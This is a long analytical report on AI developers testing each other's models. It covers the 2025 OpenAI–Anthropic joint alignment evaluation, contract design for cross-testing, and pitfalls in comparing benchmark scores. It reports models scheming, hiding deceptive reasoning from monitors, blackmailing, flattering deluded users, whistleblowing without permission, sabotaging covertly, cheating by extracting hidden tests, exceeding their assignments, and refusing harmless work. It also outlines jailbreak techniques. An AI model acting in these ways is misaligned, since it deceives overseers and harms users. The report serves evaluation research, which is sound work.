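SBS's version deserves the most weight because it follows the original report closely and keeps its uncertainty. Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, took the claim from a podcast's summary of other reporting. It may be right, but it is several steps removed from anyone who took part. It seems reasonably well supported that lawyers were working on a text in early 2026, but whether the companies signed it, dropped it or returned to it later is unconfirmed.

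The contract's main value would have been permission to run the tests, since any customer can pay for access to a commercial API. AI companies' ordinary terms of use can forbid what a competitor's testers need to do, and an account that sends thousands of requests about weapons or hacking looks like an attacker's. A contract could also guarantee that access would continue after an embarrassing finding.

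Excluding unreleased models is a serious limit, because OpenAI could not have warned Anthropic about a fault in time for Anthropic to delay a launch. The tests could still have informed the tester's own next release. For instance, OpenAI might find that a Claude model already on sale conceals failed work, and then look for the same behaviour in a GPT model still in training.

The ban on keeping data is harder to judge because the reports don't define "data". A ban that covers only customer records and technical secrets wouldn't hinder the tester. But if it covers the model's answers, the tester would have to delete the evidence for its conclusions and couldn't later check whether an odd result was an early sign of something worse.

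### Musk's proposal for tests before release

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has proposed that AI companies test each other's models before release. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2026, he said he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let competitors run a test harness on each model. He compared the present system to students grading their own homework. He conceded that peer review might not be perfect, but thought it far more likely to reveal problems. He said xAI's competitors had not accepted the idea.

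Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* covered an earlier version of the proposal, in which Musk suggested a week or two of early access. The government would step in only if a company had a known security problem and was not working to fix it. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, and competitors have that knowledge.

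Testing before release would remove the most serious limitation of the reported OpenAI–Anthropic plan, but a week or two is very little time. A tester has to connect its harness, learn how the model responds, improve its elicitation and confirm any surprising results. It could probably find a serious jailbreak in that time, but it could not observe a model carrying out a three-week project. The developer would also have little time to fix any problems the tester found.

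Having every company test every competitor's models would also become harder as the number of companies grows. With five American companies and three Chinese ones, each new model would go to seven competitors. One round of launches by all eight would require 56 tests, and a ninth company would make it 72. Each test would give another company's staff access to an unreleased model and rely on that company's security to protect it. Choosing two testers per model by lot would avoid most of this burden but lose some coverage.

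Trust between American and Chinese companies is low as well. About two weeks after Musk spoke, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying its models through large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI is unlikely to give early access to its next model to a company it accuses of copying its released ones.

### Why competitors hesitate to sign

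Even two American companies that know each other well have reasons to limit what they share. A safety test looks for weaknesses, and a competitor is better placed than almost anyone to exploit them. If Anthropic learned that a GPT model often failed at long accounting tasks, its sales staff could use that to win customers. Ehsan notes that the tested company bears the commercial cost immediately, while the safety benefit is spread widely. The tester also takes a risk, because the company that runs the API can log every prompt, including private evaluations that took the tester months to write. If those prompts ended up in training data, the tester could no longer trust its own tests on that company's models.

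The tester could also use its access for distillation, which means training its own model on the thousands of answers it collects from a stronger one. A cap on the number of requests gives some protection, because a safety test probably needs far fewer answers than a training run. The protection is weakest in capability evaluations, because they require many long attempts at difficult tasks, and records of a model solving such tasks are the kind of material a competitor would most like to train on.

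Legal liability is a subtler obstacle. Suppose a competitor warns a developer in writing that the developer's model helps people attack hospitals' computers. The developer releases the model anyway, and somebody uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers can then use the warning to show that the developer knew of the risk. Musk said "the liability in that case would be enormous", according to Ehsan, who argues that voluntary cross-testing may therefore be unstable. A company that agrees to tests is at a disadvantage because it acquires a record of warnings that it could have avoided by refusing. Requiring every company by law to accept tests would remove that disadvantage.

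This argument is plausible, though Ehsan cites no court case, but it is weaker than it seems. A developer that fixes the fault before release has a document showing that it acted responsibly. Its own testers also write down warnings, so refusing outside tests would not keep warnings out of its records. The developer has most to fear from a warning it believes is mistaken, because it must either delay the launch over what it considers a false alarm or release the model and risk having to explain that decision in court. A lawyer could reasonably advise against inviting many such warnings from a competitor.

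A competitor has a motive to report faults in a rival's model. If a report from Google delays an OpenAI launch by a month, Google has another month to win customers. Google could exaggerate a minor fault, or choose conditions under which the model behaves badly and say little about how unusual they are. The best defence is to require enough detail for others to reproduce the finding. If OpenAI's own staff can reproduce a jailbreak, it is real regardless of Google's motive. The motive also has a benefit, because a tester that wants to find faults will put more effort into elicitation.

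Testers may also go easy on each other, which is harder to detect than exaggeration because a fault that nobody looked for leaves nothing to reproduce. If OpenAI publishes a harsh report on Anthropic's model, Anthropic may respond with a harsh report on OpenAI's. Both companies would sell more if customers thought both were safe, so each could come to write gentle reports in order to receive them. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market and do little to improve safety. A developer therefore has another reason to trust a competitor's warnings more than its reassurances, especially when the two companies test each other regularly.

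### Two disputes over access

Access can also end suddenly. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API for breaking its terms of service, which prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was systematically comparing it with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relays reporting by WIRED. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and responses to requests about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

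OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic agreed that such testing was standard. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Anthropic's promise that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies tested each other's models that summer and published the weaknesses they found.

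The dispute was about purpose, which is difficult to monitor through an API. If OpenAI asks Claude a thousand questions about self-harm, it learns how safe Claude is and also how to make GPT answer better. Using the answers to improve GPT arguably helps to develop a competing product, but it also makes that product safer. A general permission for "safety evaluation" leaves the companies to argue about such cases after the fact, when one of them can cut off the other's access.

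OpenAI was on the other side of a similar dispute in 2026. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool that ran on several companies' models. Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI said it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

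OpenAI extended the access, so the deadline passed without a cutoff. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds the more capable Astra models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams with making it possible. The Standard reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. The deal settled the dispute over supply. Musk's separate lawsuit against OpenAI had already failed in May.

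This was a sales contract, and it gave SpaceX no special right to test anything. It is still encouraging for cross-testing, because two companies with a history of broken contracts and lawsuits took about three months to agree on rules for using a model's outputs. But SpaceX wanted a better product and OpenAI presumably wanted the revenue. A testing agreement brings in no sales, so the companies have less reason to persist when negotiations become difficult.

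### Clauses for a usable agreement

Suppose a developer, Northgate, plans to release a model on 1 June and has agreed to let a competitor, Southgate, test it (both companies are invented). They would have to settle at least six matters in the contract.

The contract should identify the exact model version being tested, and its standing instructions and tools. An API lets the owner change the model behind a name without telling the tester, so Northgate should promise to keep the version fixed during the tests. If Northgate trains the model further before June, it should tell Southgate what changed and let Southgate repeat the affected tests.

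Southgate needs to test Northgate's model with its safeguards on, to see what customers will get, and with them off, to measure the model's abilities. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, for instance, an older model answers it. A competitor testing Fable 5's knowledge of biology with the classifiers on could therefore end up grading the older model. If Northgate refuses to switch its safeguards off, it should at least mark which answers they affected. If it agrees, only a few named people at Southgate should have access to the model without safeguards, because it is dangerous.

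Southgate's report has to arrive while Northgate can still act on it before release. Access might begin on 20 April, with the main report due on 11 May and a written reply on 25 May. Southgate should report anything urgent within a day. Northgate may refuse to share the model before launch, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently planned to do. In that case, Southgate should use the results for its own later models, and neither company should describe the exercise as a check on the release.

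The access contract should let Southgate keep its prompts, its scores and short extracts that support its findings, while a third-party assessor holds the full record for a year. A ban on keeping any data would protect Northgate's secrets but leave Southgate unable to support its findings. The contract should forbid Southgate to train on the answers and Northgate to train on the prompts. It should list the permitted uses, as the Frontier Model Forum does, and state whether Southgate may use what it learns to improve its own model's safety. If either company gets a new owner, the contract should let the other end access and require both to preserve the existing evidence.

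**Right to publish.** Northgate needs time, perhaps 30 days, to remove details that would help attackers, but it should not be able to block publication of the findings. Before testing starts, the companies should agree to publish a list of every test they planned, including any they dropped or the model passed, to discourage leniency. Northgate's reply should appear in the same document to help readers spot exaggeration.

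Northgate should answer each serious warning in writing before the release, and a named senior person should sign the answer. Northgate can fix the fault, explain why it thinks the finding is wrong, or accept the risk and give its reasons. Southgate shouldn't be able to block the launch, because it would profit from the delay. If the companies still disagree about a severe danger, the third-party assessor should repeat the test before 1 June, and Northgate should agree in advance to wait for the result.

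## Testing a competitor's model directly: the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment evaluations on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores are no guide to any model on sale today. The exercise is still worth studying because the two reports describe in detail what a developer can learn by testing a competitor's model and how easily it can misread the results.

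### Models, access and rules

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can answer with or without this kind of reasoning. Each company also tested its own models for comparison. Customers could already use all six models, so the findings came too late to affect any decision to release them.

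*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company tested the other's models through the public API. Each also relaxed some of the filters that run outside its own models, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which had extra instructions and filters and might have behaved better.

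Each company chose which of its in-house tests to run and changed them as little as possible. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of seriously misunderstanding how either company's models worked.

The two companies had unequal access to each other's models. OpenAI's report quotes long passages of Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic could not use tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its own testing software did not work well with the part of the API that o3-pro needed.

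### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI (2025) first tested the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority a model should give to instructions from different people. A business that builds a product on a model gives the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which users should not be able to override. In two of the tests, OpenAI put a secret in the system prompt and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got a perfect score on the easier test. On the harder one, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In one failure, Opus 4 recognised the trick and refused to reveal the password, but quoted it while explaining the refusal.

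The third test used longer conversations in which a user pushed the model to break a standing instruction. Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3. This was partly expected, because human testers had written the prompts by searching for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody had searched for. The test also counted some good responses as failures. When the system prompt told the models to speak only in poems and a user described a medical emergency, every model gave plain advice instead.

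To test resistance to jailbreaking, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it or burying it in distracting instructions, which produced roughly 1,200 prompts. An automated grader scored the answers, and the main measure covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader's mistakes. It tended to reward blunt refusals and penalise subtler ones. In one case, a landlord who disliked certain groups of tenants asked for a professional way to put them off. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude, so a developer that saw only the scores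 would have thought Claude easier to jailbreak than it was.

One real difference was that Claude was more likely than o3 to answer a harmful request when the user rephrased it as a question about the past. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so even more often. Claude also resisted some requests in languages such as Guaraní, apparently because it didn't understand them. A later model with better Guaraní might well comply, so a developer should not count this lack of understanding as a safeguard.

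In another jailbreak test, models had to act as maths tutors and never give away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did extremely well, beating Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. It resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as an urgent exam, but was more likely to accept a claim that the rules had changed during the conversation, whereas o3 was more vulnerable to the appeals than to the claimed rule change. Two models with similar scores can therefore need different protections. In the most effective prompt, which fooled all but one of the models, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor reviewing the model's teaching.

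OpenAI next tested hallucination, the tendency to state false claims as fact. It asked the models questions about real people and short factual questions, without letting them search the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but also gave few correct answers. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors, and GPT-4o did best.

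On the short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so the models differed mainly in how often they guessed. Refusing more questions did not always make the remaining answers reliable. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and got only a quarter of the rest right. A customer can learn little from the test about a product with web search, because the questions were almost trivial for current models with browsing on.

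The last group of tests covered scheming. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to design 13 scenarios that put a model under pressure to cheat. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the test is whether it claims to have finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, for a total of 1,300 runs per model. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on schemed more. There was almost no difference between the two companies overall. Results varied so much between scenarios that a few could dominate a model's average, so OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never or rarely schemed.

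When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so openly in its reasoning text, whereas Opus 4 often avoided any words that suggested deception, even while preparing a misleading answer. A developer that built a monitor by studying o3 could therefore miss deception in another company's model.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 with its refusals largely removed. It played the part of users and invented situations for the model under test, starting from 250 short scenarios. Another copy of Claude graded the transcripts, almost always blind to which model had produced them. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean nothing because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios, but they think clear gaps between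 models generally reflect real differences in behaviour.

The models differed most clearly in how readily they helped with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with requests about illegal drugs, weapons and violent attacks. In most cases the auditor only had to ask, though it sometimes had to try again or offer a flimsy excuse. Opus 4 helped with many of the same requests, but usually less fully and only after a more elaborate excuse. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.

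Anthropic then checked this with a second auditor, which chose its own approach instead of working from prepared scenarios. It examined each model 50 times, for about half an hour each time. OpenAI's models again looked somewhat easier to misuse than Anthropic's, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. A company that read about only one of these tests would have judged o3 differently depending on which one it read about.

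Anthropic also measured excessive caution. In about 4% of conversations, o3 clearly refused a low-risk request, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI found that Claude refused far more often, but it was counting the times a model declined to answer a factual question, while Anthropic was counting refusals to do harmless work in sensitive areas, especially cybersecurity. A summary of each model's refusal rate is therefore useless unless it names the test.

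Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In the most worrying cases, a simulated user described what seemed to be delusions. The model usually pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but after the user ignored this for a few turns, it started to encourage the delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. A test that ended after the first reply would have missed the problem.

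All the models occasionally engaged in whistleblowing, reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Opus 4 did so somewhat more often than the others. In one invented case, GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters after discovering that luxury hotels were getting far more water than the slums. The auditor had made this easy by showing the model a file of press contacts just beforehand. The case shows that GPT-4.1 could act this way, but not how often it would do so with a real customer.

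Anthropic had less success testing self-preservation and strategic deception. The auditor often failed to set up these complicated scenarios properly, and the grader failed to track the consequences of the model's actions, so Bowman and colleagues report no scores for them. In a separate set of hand-built scenarios that gave models opportunities for blackmail and other harmful behaviour, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with the others. GPT-4.1 was about level with the Claude Sonnet models across all the harmful behaviour in this set. Anthropic regards these results as proof that each model will misbehave under some prompts, and advises against using the results to rank models.

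The last test, SHADE-Arena, measured models' ability to carry out hidden sabotage as well as their tendency to do so. In each simulated task, a model has to complete an ordinary job and a harmful side job while another model watches for anything suspicious. Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models. But Anthropic attributes most of the difference to its own software, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. That could have held back o3 and o4-mini in particular, since they reason at every turn.

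Anthropic's software handicapped OpenAI's models, which made them look safer. This is the most dangerous kind of mistake for a developer that relies on a competitor's tests. Anthropic tried to correct for it by comparing each model's success on the harmful task with its success on the ordinary one. By that measure, o4-mini was better at sabotage than its general ability would suggest, and o3 was worse. None of the models succeeded at sabotage often enough to cause Anthropic acute concern.

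### Limits that both companies admit

Both companies had developed some of their tests by looking for faults in their own models. OpenAI built almost all of its scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic designed the blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. One would expect this to make each company's own models look worse than its competitor's.

A company's own tests may also be unusually easy on its models. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes most of the developer's tests, and then releases it. After that, passing is no longer clear evidence that the model is aligned, because the model may have learned to handle those particular cases or to recognise a test. A competitor's tests avoid some of this problem because nobody has adjusted the model to pass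 them. The scores alone don't show whether a company's own tests are unusually hard or unusually easy on its models.

Neither company knew the other's models as well as its own. In most of its tests, Anthropic wrote the tools into the text of the conversation, an approach it had developed for Claude, instead of using the tool system in OpenAI's API. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic thinks this distorted the most complicated tests but did little to change its findings on misuse and sycophancy. Anthropic also ran Claude without extended reasoning in the main audit, in which o3 did well.

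OpenAI's attempt to be fair to Claude put its own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's API has a separate slot for instructions from the business that builds a product. Claude's API had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the slot out of the comparison. When OpenAI put the tutor's instructions there, o3's score rose to above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's to above 0.75. Leaving the slot out made the comparison between companies more equal, but it made the results a worse guide to what OpenAI's customers would get.

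The scenarios were artificial, and Opus 4 and o3 both sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. This may have made them behave better, but artificial scenarios can also provoke misbehaviour that would almost never happen in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore cautions against using the results to estimate how often models misbehave in the real world, and Anthropic makes a similar point.

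Anthropic concluded that no model it tested was "egregiously misaligned". Some of its confidence came from the models having been on sale for some time, which made further major surprises less likely. That was reasonable for these six models, but an unreleased model has no such record, even if it gets the same scores.

### What the companies learned

Anthropic's findings mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. Anthropic's criticisms of OpenAI's models on misuse and sycophancy matched problems OpenAI was already working on, and its good results for o3 agreed with OpenAI's own. The new information was about subjects OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing and the odd spiritual language that some models drifted into during very long conversations. OpenAI also learned that its jailbreak grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of its own models, so testing only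 its own models would have made the grader seem more accurate.

Anthropic says the exercise gave it new evidence about alignment, robustness and how well its models follow instructions, but it gives few details. OpenAI's report describes several findings that could be what Anthropic means, including Claude's vulnerability to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past and its tendency to refuse factual questions it might have answered. Anthropic may have known about some of these already. It later found that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, though it does not attribute either improvement to OpenAI's tests.

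The companies disagreed about how much work the exercise involved. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wanted more standard software to make the next round easier. Anthropic thought joint exercises take a lot of organisation and expected them to remain a small part of its safety testing. It preferred to publish test materials that anyone could use, and was working to release SHADE-Arena, the blackmail scenarios and its auditing agent. Published tests reach many more developers, but a competitor's private tests are less likely to have ended up in a model's training data.

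### What a third developer could have used

If Google had read both reports in August 2025 while preparing a new Gemini model, it would have had good reason to add several tests, such as harmful questions rephrased as history and long conversations with a user who seems deluded. It could also have run Anthropic's published materials on Gemini, and neither step would have required it to trust the rankings.

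Google could not have used the reports to skip any of its own tests, because they contained no results for Gemini and mostly concerned how models tend to behave. A good result for o3 on sycophancy would not have shown whether Gemini could help somebody make a biological weapon.

The results were also too mixed to conclude that reasoning makes models safe. Much of the evidence suggested that it does, but Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and OpenAI itself found no consistent pattern in the scheming tests. OpenAI drew attention to the strong results of reasoning models across the exercise. It had just launched GPT-5, which brought reasoning to all its users, and a developer selling a reasoning model has an incentive to emphasise such results.

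Claims about the newer models need the same care. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, and Anthropic reported progress in Opus 4.1, but neither company had tested the other's new model in this exercise. By the day of publication, readers therefore had a competitor's findings only for the older models.

A regular series of tests would have helped with this. According to iAfrica, the companies wanted the exercise to lead to a framework for future joint work. They do not appear to have published a second round by December 2026, and the later contract talks had produced no confirmed agreement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has instead arranged for four outside organisations to examine its systems, with access to source code and training data. Anthropic's testers used a public API and did not have that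 access.

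## Putting two developers' results on one scale

Suppose Google reads in a competitor's system card that a new model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Google's own model solved 45% of what appears to be the same set. Google can't yet conclude that its model is the weaker one, because the competitor may have allowed more time, provided better tools or counted successes differently. Any of these can change which model comes out ahead, so Google should first check eight conditions in both tests:

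| Condition | What to find out | What to do if the tests differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Are the tasks, instructions and answer checks identical, and are any faulty? | Compare only the sound tasks that both models attempted |
| Model version | Which saved stage of training did each company test, and which did it release? | Treat each version as a separate model |
| Harness | What could the model remember, and which tools did it have? | Run one's own model in both harnesses |
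| Elicitation | How much time, text and tuning did the testers allow? | Compare at equal budgets, and check whether scores were still rising |
| Attempts | Is the score for one attempt, or for the best of several? | Get the result of every attempt and recalculate |
| Safeguards | Were refusals and filters on or off? | Repeat the test under the competitor's setting |
| Cheating | How did the testers look for it and score it? | Calculate the score under each rule |
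| Test recognition | Did the model write that it might be in a test? | Give less weight to good behaviour in those runs |

### Tasks and versions

Reporting scores on the same public benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, isn't enough for two companies to meet the first condition. SWE-bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, shows why. It has 731 public tasks taken from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI's audit software, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while a group of software engineers found 249.

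The faults can raise or lower a score. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct code fails, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Removing the 200 tasks that OpenAI considers broken leaves 531, so at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks. A lead of five percentage points is only about 37 tasks, so a model with that lead on the whole benchmark could still trail on the remaining 531 tasks.

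A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tests that are too easy to pass, so the two estimates are compatible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. As recently as February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* had recommended SWE-bench Pro because an older benchmark had become contaminated.

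A small change to the instructions can affect results more than the choice of model. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack simulated open-source projects outside its assignment. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. If a competitor ran this test without the prohibition and Google ran it with one, Google's model could look much safer even if it were more likely to overstep under the same instructions.

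Model versions cause a similar problem because companies keep training a model after outsiders first test it. In April, AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A competitor that compared its model with the April result would have been comparing it with a version that Anthropic had already improved on.

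### Harness and elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses conversations that grow too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

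The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result.

Many people nevertheless compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely Astra's 99.9% appeared next to the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web had made this comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness as Sol, which was still well ahead, but the mismatched comparison greatly exaggerated the gap.

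The same mistake can also reverse the models' ranking. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Astra, Sol's much stronger successor, scored 17.5% in the Standard harness at low effort. Somebody who compared that with Sol's 38.3% would rank Sol higher. Astra's score also comes from a different set of games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish.

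ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, but this can still favour some models, because discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on it. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer the harness that gives its models higher scores, but it is right that customers use something closer to that harness. A developer that wants to know what an attacker could get out of a model should pay most attention to the higher score, since the attacker can choose the harness.

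Elicitation also includes the budget for each run. AISI normally limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. Under the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

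Time limits can have the same effect. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run to break in and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both succeeded in every completed run. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, most of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have been failures, and a reader might have concluded that only the newer model could break in.

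### Attempts, safeguards and cheating

A company can report how often a model succeeds on one attempt, or how many tasks it solves at least once in several attempts. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI reported a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for Astra on a test of software reverse engineering.

Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest. It scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Model B has a 30% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. It scores 30% with one attempt, but its chance of solving a task at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Model A therefore scores higher with one attempt and model B with four, though both results are correct. The four-attempt score is more relevant to an attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. If the first failure would set off an alarm, the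 single-attempt score is more useful.

Safeguards can hide a difference in ability between models or create a false one. AISI turned off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results reflect what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. A competitor that tested its own model on the same network with filters on could wrongly conclude that its model was less capable than Astra.

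Tests of a model's behaviour have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond the authorised target when faced with a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra never did. A competitor should confirm that Astra also ran without those safeguards before treating the difference as an improvement in the model itself.

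The scoring of cheating produced the widest range of results in any recent case. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks Sol packaged exploits in its draft answers to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

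| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Under METR's usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. If one developer failed to detect cheating by its own model, while a competitor detected cheating by its model and scored it as failure, the first developer's model could look much stronger for that reason alone.

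METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It looked at the long-term trend and at other scores that OpenAI had provided, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, but it means METR's conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own tests.

None of the three rules is right for every purpose. A company that wants to know whether Sol can complete programming work honestly should count cheating as failure. But a model that steals a hidden answer has shown some ability to hack, and scoring that attempt as zero hides this. METR also notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. Developers should therefore publish the number of detected cheating attempts and what the model did in them, so that a competitor can apply its own rule.

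### Models that recognise a test

METR also found that Sol often reasoned about its test environment. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose one model oversteps its instructions in 8% of tests and 8% of real tasks, while another does so in 2% of tests but 12% of real tasks. The second model would look safer on test scores, although it is more dangerous to release.

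A tester can get some idea of this effect by comparing the model's behaviour in runs where it mentions a test with its behaviour in other runs. This requires access to the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR but a competitor using a public API may not get. The check is also partial, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. A developer that reads all of its model's reasoning will probably report more signs of recognition than one that reads little, and this shouldn't count against its model.

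An improvement in behaviour can therefore be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from Sol's faults being so obvious, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR says it could become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection. Test recognition can also distort capability evaluations, because a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills could appear less capable than one that tries its best.

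### One tester and several models

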